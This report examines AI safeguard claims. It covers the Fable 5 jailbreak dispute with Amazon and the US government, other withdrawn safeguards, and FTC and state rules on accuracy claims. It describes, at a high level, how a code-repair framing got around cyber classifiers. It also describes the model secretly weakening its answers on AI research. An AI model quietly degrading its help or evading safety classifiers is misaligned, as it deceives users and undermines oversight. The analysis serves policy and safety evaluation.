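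Within days, a security researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said it had found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content, and that overcoming the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers.

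That reply is plausible, especially since even professional testers had trouble telling which model had answered them. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, using records that outsiders don't have.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

A second report had much greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's.

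It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

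The next day, 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time and suspended both models for everyone that evening, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes senior officials trying for about a day to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix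 the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But a source on the company's side says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company wrote that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. It argued that if a flaw like this justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

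Officials, however, believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, Herrera and Nolan report. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Some officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but Nolan notes the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

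Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department, to review Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail, but had got the model to repair faulty code and test the repairs, which defenders need every day. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

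About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter is good evidence of what experts thought about the models' abilities, but weaker evidence about the bypass. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen as its reviewer, believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and she wrote that her colleagues had signed without seeing it.

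Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, partly supports both sides. An attacker could have used the same process to look for vulnerabilities, because a model must find a flaw before it can repair it. But the process did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was autonomously combining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, offers the most specific evidence. It reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the 12 June statement had left out. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

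These results strongly suggest that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get, but don't show how much the technique could have unlocked. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and a weaker model's success on that code doesn't show what Fable 5 might have found in other software. A better test would have applied the technique to flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

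Officials also had a reasonable concern about the filter. Fable 5 at first refused to look for security problems, but the researchers got it to do so within days of its release. Anthropic answered that the researchers had only entered the safety margin, where the classifiers block tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. That explanation works for finding simple flaws, but it is less convincing for the exploit code, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 is supposed to block.

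None of this shows that a shutdown was the right response. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer is known to have achieved. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced this decision. The company was already fighting the administration in court over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

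### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, as does OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this but gave no figure, so users can't weigh these false alarms against the classifier's benefit. Moussouris had predicted this kind of harm to defensive work and, after the models returned, complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while the bugs remain.

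According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led to the order.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions, which suggests that at least part of the original margin was unnecessary.

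### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scorer rates a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results.

| Criterion | Question | What earns a high score |
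|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works at once, with little skill |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public |

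Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The total sets a minimum, which the scorer can raise, for example if the jailbreak exposes a severe flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the process ends at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, because in Anthropic's example no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The rule is sensible, but it makes the score depend heavily on which tools and models the scorer compares against.

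By Anthropic's account of the Amazon case, capability gain was zero and the bypass would be rated CJS-0. If officials were right that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, the score would be above zero and the other three criteria would also count. The two sides could have used the scale to see exactly where they disagreed, but not to settle who was right.

The draft also leaves open who would do the scoring. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and plans to use it to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. Anthropic hopes companies and governments will use the same terms, but the draft does not give the job of scoring to an independent body, so a developer could end up grading the flaws in its own product. The ban on lowering a score would not prevent a developer from rating capability gain too low in the first place.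 Outsiders could check that rating by trying the same tasks on other models, if someone gave them the details of the jailbreak.

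## Which safeguards were dropped for reasons other than accuracy?

OpenAI withdrew its 2023 text classifier because it was inaccurate. Other safeguards were dropped because people objected to them or because the company behind them turned to other work. Accuracy was not the stated reason in any of the four cases below, although researchers found serious faults in two of the tools.

| Safeguard | Announced | Purpose | Main objection | What happened | Notice of the change |
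|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanning | August 2021 | Find known child abuse images in iCloud Photos | Governments could extend it to other images | Apple dropped it in December 2022 | Statement to the press |
| OpenAI's Media Manager | May 2024 | Let creators keep their work out of AI training | It left the work to creators and ignored past training | Still missing in January 2025 | None reported |
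| Google Jigsaw's Perspective API | 2017 | Score comments for toxicity | Bias and poorly documented changes | Closes on 31 December 2026 | Dated notice on its website |
| Hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Stop others using the model to build advanced AI | Users couldn't tell when it was holding back | Anthropic made the limits visible | Public statements and an apology |

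### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos for known child abuse images as American users uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Apple also announced a separate feature, released that December, that warns children about sexually explicit photos in Messages.

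The photo system looked only for copies of pictures that child safety organisations had already identified. An algorithm called NeuralHash turned each picture into a short code, or hash, which was supposed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly cropped the picture. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list, then upload the encrypted result with a small copy of the photo. Apple could not open any of these results until an account had enough matches, initially 30. In effect, each match supplied one piece of the key needed to open them. Apple would then check the small copies with a second hash, and a human reviewer would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

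The threshold is the reason the claimed error rate was so low. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photos with hashes from the main American database of child abuse images and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a real rate of one in a million. (Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but it is only about 33-fold.) If false matches are independent, an account with *N* photos will have an average of *λ* = *N*/1,000,000 of them. The chance of 30 or more is the sum, over *k* = 30, 31, 32 and so on, of

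*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

This chance reaches one in a trillion only when an account holds about 5.8 million photos. Apple wrote that it had allowed for accounts larger than any that existed.

Real photo libraries don't fit the assumption of independence very well, because people take many similar pictures. If one photo of a birthday party matches by mistake, ten others taken in the same minute may match too. Some subjects also cause more errors than others. In 2026, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reported several pairs of different-looking faces with identical hashes after running NeuralHash on only about 65,000 images. An ideal hash of the same length would need about 280 trillion images to produce a match. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. These collisions are a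 good reason not to treat the errors as random, but they alone don't show how many innocent accounts would have reached 30 matches, because two faces that match each other do not necessarily match anything on Apple's list.

A low rate of accidental errors is also weak evidence that a system resists deliberate misuse. Soon after the announcement, researchers showed that they could alter a harmless picture so that its hash matched a different picture's. An attacker could do this 30 times, so the threshold would not protect someone they wanted to frame. The second hash and the human reviewer might, since the reviewer would see harmless pictures. The blog Educated Guesswork found nothing very surprising in the early collisions, except that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices.

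The more serious worry was that a government might force Apple to look for other images, such as political ones. The error rate would then be irrelevant, because the system would be working correctly when it flagged someone. The digital rights group EFF warned that Apple's plan would open a "backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship around the world". Apple answered that it would list only hashes supplied by child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, give every user the same list and let auditors check it. It also said its reviewers would reject anything other than child abuse images. These measures would have made secret misuse much harder. But Apple also relied on a promise to refuse government demands, which is weaker protection than encryption, especially if a law requires the company to break that promise.

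Apple delayed its system for scanning photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Its statement to Wired, quoted in the mjtsai blog post *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning*, said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data". TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) is therefore slightly unfair in saying that Apple gave Wired no indication of why it dropped the system. Apple gave fuller reasons in 2023, after a child safety group challenged the decision. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Apple's director of user privacy said that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to "bulk surveillance". Apple's critics had made much the same argument.

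AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead* suggests Apple also had a technical reason to drop the plan, because the flagging system would have been impossible under the end-to-end encryption it had just announced for iCloud Photos. That encryption prevents Apple from reading stored photos, but the claim is doubtful because Apple had designed its servers to open the small copies without the key to the photos themselves. Still, the exception would have been awkward to present to the public alongside the new encryption.

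Apple's withdrawal of the plan was only partly quiet. Apple had launched it with detailed technical papers but ended it with a short statement, which even TidBITS, a specialist Apple publication, missed at the time. Still, the news reached a general audience within days, for example through KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose that Apple has not disclosed.

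### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say whether the company could train its models on their work. Website owners could already block OpenAI's web crawler with a line of code. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI will release a Media Manager tool in 2025* points out that many artists post their work on sites they don't control, and that other people copy and repost it. OpenAI called its existing options "incomplete solutions".

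OpenAI's Media Manager was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video in many places at once. Like Apple's system, it would have had to find copies of known works, but in four media and for any creator who asked. The company said it would need to build a "first-ever tool of its kind", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s “media manager” will let creators choose how their content is used* (2024).

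Creators objected immediately. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a musician who complained that the plan did nothing about work OpenAI had already collected. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded the non-profit Fairly Trained, argued that most creators would never hear of the tool, but that companies would use it to defend training on their work. Both objections would apply even if Media Manager recognised every work perfectly, because they concern the need for creators to act and the use of work already collected.

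In OpenAI's last reported comment, in August 2024, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Media Manager was still in development. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) notes that the tool was not among the products OpenAI launched that December. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the company had stopped mentioning it. The target of "by 2025" was ambiguous, and VentureBeat had taken it to mean during 2025. A former employee told TechCrunch "I don't think it was a priority" and could not remember anyone working on it, as quoted in mjtsai's *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025).

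It is unclear what happened to the project after January 2025. OpenAI may have quietly dropped it, but slow development would also explain the silence.

### Google's Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free classifier of toxic comments, which it defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion. According to OODA Loop, The New York Times planned to use the tool to open comments on most of its articles. In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day and "measurably reducing toxicity".

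Researchers also came to rely on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers about or using the tool. Researchers used it as a measuring instrument in 140 of them, of which 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered text for training AI models and 61 evaluated such models. Using the same classifier to filter a model's training text and then to grade the model can hide mistakes. For example, if Perspective wrongly removes a dialect from the training text, its scores may not show that the model handles that dialect badly.

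Some of the classifier's weaknesses were known early, partly because Jigsaw published them. In Jigsaw's own tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Other researchers found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English and missed implicit hate speech. In one study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The scores were also easy to misread. Perspective gave each comment a score from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw had scaled these scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7, a threshold researchers often used, meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection. On a website where 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 11%.

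Jigsaw retrained the model over time without giving researchers a fixed version to cite. When one team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by about half. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues call the retraining "silent", but also mention a group where Jigsaw announced some of the updates.

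Jigsaw announced on Perspective's website, in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that it would handle requests for access until February. Users had at least ten months' warning, far more than OpenAI gave users of its text classifier. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

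After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement or score new text to compare with it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help researchers repeat old measurements but not score new text. They want Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data, or hand the project to another organisation. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

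Websites that still use Perspective have to find a replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it may share some of Perspective's faults. OpenAI offers a free moderation classifier, but the company can change the underlying model without users noticing, so websites that switch to it would still depend on a model they don't control.

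Perspective did poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, but better than classifiers built by academics. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors have not received the same scrutiny, so the documented failures don't show that Perspective was worse than its rivals.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

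Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that openly passed risky questions to a weaker model, and with another safeguard that users could not see. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing advanced language models, for instance with designing AI chips. It would do this without telling the user, through changes to the prompt or to the model's internal workings.

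Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026), as revised two days later. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that national security was a concern, for example if foreign adversaries used Claude to optimise their chips.

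The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI tend to be heavy users.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the paragraph on launch day. Ready, a software developer whose small travel company trains its own AI models, argues that the line between advanced AI research and ordinary product development is blurred. After a bad answer, a developer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was impossible or the hidden safeguard had affected the answer. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that if Anthropic wanted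 to slow AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own leading model for that research and let everyone else have access.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable 5 through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard must be more robust, and so takes longer to build, because users can probe it to find its limits. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

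This is a real trade-off, but counting false positives doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A developer who sees a mistaken block can rephrase the request, complain or use another model. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build a product on it. Anthropic's revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, though the company did not report this problem in the version it launched.

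Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By September, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* rated this classifier among the company's most precise for Fable 5, but it gives no error rates. To discourage coordinated attacks, according to the same page, Anthropic charges for requests this classifier blocks before the model has answered, so a developer blocked by mistake may have to pay for the refusal.

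Companies usually publicize a safeguard when they launch it and withdraw it quietly, but Anthropic did the reverse. It introduced the limits on page 13 of a 319-page document, then used statements to the press and a post to developers to announce that it was ending the secrecy while keeping the limits. The safeguard could fairly be called secret in how it treated individual requests, but Anthropic had disclosed the policy on launch day, and readers found it within hours. The revised card no longer contains the original description, but its change log records that Anthropic replaced it.

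### Why were these safeguards dropped?

Public rejection best explains why Apple abandoned its plan and Anthropic changed course. Apple took 16 months to do so, and Anthropic took about a day. Anthropic's choice was easier because it could keep its limits and use the visible fallback it had already built for other subjects. Apple's critics objected to the scanning itself, so telling users about it more clearly would not have satisfied them.

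Apple had argued that its design for finding known child abuse images was more private than scanning photos on company servers, as other large companies do. By dropping the design, Apple avoided the risk of wider surveillance but gave up a tool that might have found those images in iCloud Photos.

OpenAI promised Media Manager but had not released it, so outsiders could not measure its errors. The former employee's account suggests it was a low priority, but one person's memory can't rule out technical or legal difficulties.

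Jigsaw essentially said it closed Perspective because newer tools had replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues found that none of the newer tools both kept its versions fixed and clearly defined what it measured. Websites may not need either quality, so demand for Perspective could have fallen even though researchers still lack a good substitute. Jigsaw's closure notice gives no usage figures that would show whether demand fell.

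Cost could also have contributed, particularly for Perspective, which Google offered for free for almost a decade. Jigsaw did not give cost as a reason, and without usage and cost figures, outsiders can't tell whether people had stopped needing the tool or Google no longer wanted to pay for it.

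## What rules and norms should govern claims about safeguards?

American law already forbids companies to advertise a safeguard's accuracy without evidence. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced this rule against the seller of an AI-text detector advertised as 98% accurate. But the rule doesn't require companies to show customers their evidence or let anyone else test the product, and newer state laws against false safety statements cover only a few kinds of safeguard. A short standard statement of who tested what, and how, would fill much of this gap at little cost to honest companies.

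### Evidence before the advertisement

Under a 1984 FTC policy statement, advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. If an advertisement promises a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC considers, among other things, how much harm a false claim could do, what evidence would cost and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. A claim that a filter keeps weapons instructions from the public should therefore need much stronger support than a claim about a spelling checker.

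A company that had no reasonable basis for a claim when it made it has broken the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC may decide not to act. The company also needs evidence for anything a reasonable reader would take its advertisement to imply. The FTC usually asks for this evidence privately and rarely announces an investigation before it ends, so customers may rely on an unsupported figure for years before they hear of a problem.

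### What the Workado tests found

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, advertised its AI-text detector as 98% or 98.3% accurate until June 2024. The FTC's *Complaint* says that Workado had not built, trained or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy and other plain prose. The company told them that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

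The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is a true positive rate, so the FTC made the same mistake that Tom's Hardware made with OpenAI's classifier. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about 95.8% of the human texts (the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%), and its false positive rate was 4.2%.

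The table shows what that would mean for 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-written.

| Detector | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised, if 98.3% right on both kinds | 98 | 15 | 87% |
| As tested on non-academic text | 53 | 38 | 58% |
| Coin toss | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The detector was far worse than Workado claimed but far better than a coin toss. The complaint is worded more carefully than the announcement, because it makes the comparison for a user who only wants to know whether a detector would catch their own AI-written copy, and the true positive rate is the right number for that user. The announcement also described the testing as independent, but the model's developers ran the tests, so they were independent of Workado and not of the model.

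### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final on 21 August 2025. The *Decision and Order* lets the company keep selling detectors but bars it from making any claim about how well they work without reliable evidence. The company must have sufficiently recent evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. Recency matters for detectors because a figure measured on last year's AI models may not hold for this year's.

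Workado must also keep records that would let an expert check its figures. These include:

- the test data, where they came from and how many items of each kind they contained
- the steps it took to keep training texts out of the test
- its reasons for thinking that the test resembles how customers will use the product
- the full counts of right and wrong verdicts, which would have shown the difference between 53% and 74.5%

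The FTC's order against Workado lasts 20 years, and each breach can cost the company up to $53,088. Workado also had to email its subscribers that the FTC thought the company had no proof for its 98% claim. OpenAI, by comparison, only put a notice on a web page for users of its withdrawn classifier.

The FTC can demand Workado's test records, but members of the public, such as a teacher deciding whether to trust a detector's flag, cannot. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed nor the final version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) contains that duty, but both refer to a provision on a "public statement" about evidence, which suggests that an earlier draft included it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the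 Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted Workado to publish how well its detectors work. The FTC declined, replying that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

The rule penalizes unsupported claims, not weak tools. According to published figures, OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught about half the share of AI text that Workado's detector did and wrongly flagged about twice the share of human text, though the two tests used different material. But OpenAI published both error rates on the day of release, so it made no accuracy claim that its own tests contradicted.

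### Weapons scanners and face recognition

Two slightly older cases involve other kinds of safety technology but raise the same questions. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons were stopped, a school with 1,000 students would search about 500 of them every morning. The FTC's case was that no setting both detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings, though the scanners may have been able to do either one alone at some setting.

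Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged in its complaint that Evolv had helped design that test, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at their conferences. Readers therefore need to know who designed a test, who paid for it and who could change the report, as well as who ran it.

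IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias", accuracy among the world's best, and protection against being fooled by a photograph. In government tests, the software was not among the 100 best. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, supported the FTC's case against the company but did not want to define "bias", which can mean equal error rates or several other things. Instead, he argued in a second concurring statement that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must have evidence for every reasonable reading of it.

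That principle would be useful for safeguards, where companies rely on words such as "accurate" and "robust". Meta promised that its image watermark stays intact when someone crops the picture, but didn't say how much cropping. By Ferguson's reasoning, Meta would need evidence for any crop a reasonable reader might have in mind, which surely includes cropping a widescreen picture to a portrait shape.

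| | Workado | Evolv | IntelliVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI-text detector | Weapons scanner | Face recognition |
| Claim in dispute | 98% accurate | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items | Zero bias, top accuracy, cannot be fooled by a photo |
| Evidence needed for future claims | Reliable tests, studies or other evidence | Claims must not be misleading or unsupported | Reliable tests, with methods and contrary results on record |
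| What customers got | An email about the settlement | Some schools could cancel their contracts | No notice or right to cancel |
| Independent test required | No | No | No |

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against IntelliVision has the strictest evidence requirement, because it accepts only testing as evidence. Evolv's settlement did the most for customers, but it only let schools cancel their contracts and stop future payments. Ferguson explains that, under Supreme Court precedent, the part of the law the FTC used allows only orders about future conduct, so the agency could not use it to recover what schools had already paid. His colleague Melissa Holyoak thought that even cancelling the contracts went too far.

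This makes the rule a weak deterrent for a first offence. Workado charged $49 a month for its detector for about a year, and the order does not require refunds. Some companies do pay, however. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a media company that agreed to pay $880,000 in a settlement after falsely claiming that its advertising service could listen to conversations through smart devices.

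DiResta also finds that the FTC has narrowed its work on AI under President Trump but still acts against false claims about what AI products can do. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could have used to write fake reviews, because the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone. In July 2026 it proposed a policy stating that an AI company may be deceiving customers if it misstates how often its system is wrong or steers the system's answers towards undisclosed goals. A company could avoid this by telling users clearly, but a disclosure in fine print would not be enough. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page document that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give weaker help with some AI research, which was a poor way to tell users by that standard.

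### State laws on catastrophic risk

California and New York have gone further for the largest AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), forbids their developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. Statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about risk covers smaller ones too.

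New York's RAISE Act will add similar rules on 1 January 2027. PolicyRisk's summary lists the same ban on misleading claims and the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules as well as enforce the law. This power could matter more than the higher fines, because the regulator could specify what a safeguard claim has to contain.

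Both laws depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. In California's definition, a model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
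- it escapes the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's text uses the same list. Most safeguards that companies advertise are unrelated to such events. The table shows how the wording of the laws would apply to five earlier claims, though a court could read the laws differently.

| Claim | FTC's evidence rule | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| A text detector is 98% accurate | Covered | Not covered |
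| An image watermark survives cropping | Covered | Not covered |
| Software finds 97% of the hate speech a platform removes | Probably covered, if users would rely on it | Not covered |
| A classifier blocks help with biological weapons | Covered if the company advertises it | Covered |
| A filter stops people using a model for hacking | Covered if the company advertises it | Covered only if it concerns catastrophic attacks that the model carries out largely by itself |

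After Fable 5's safeguards were bypassed, Anthropic argued that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes only from information that is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's best evidence would therefore not have met that exception, although the company also wrote that the flaws were already known and minor. Minor flaws would also fall far short of the 50 deaths in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

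### What counts as good evidence?

The FTC's orders refer to tests that experts generally accept, without naming them. When the Workado order appeared, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) advised clients that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing. Researchers and governments have written guidance that could help fill this gap.

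The best-known checklist for defences against attack is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Carlini also worked on the studies that broke published defences in 2018 and 2025. Developers following the checklist should define what the attacker wants, knows and can do, then attack their own defence with methods designed for it. They should also report how well the system works when nobody attacks it. Anthropic disclosed such a result for its first classifier prototype, whose main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

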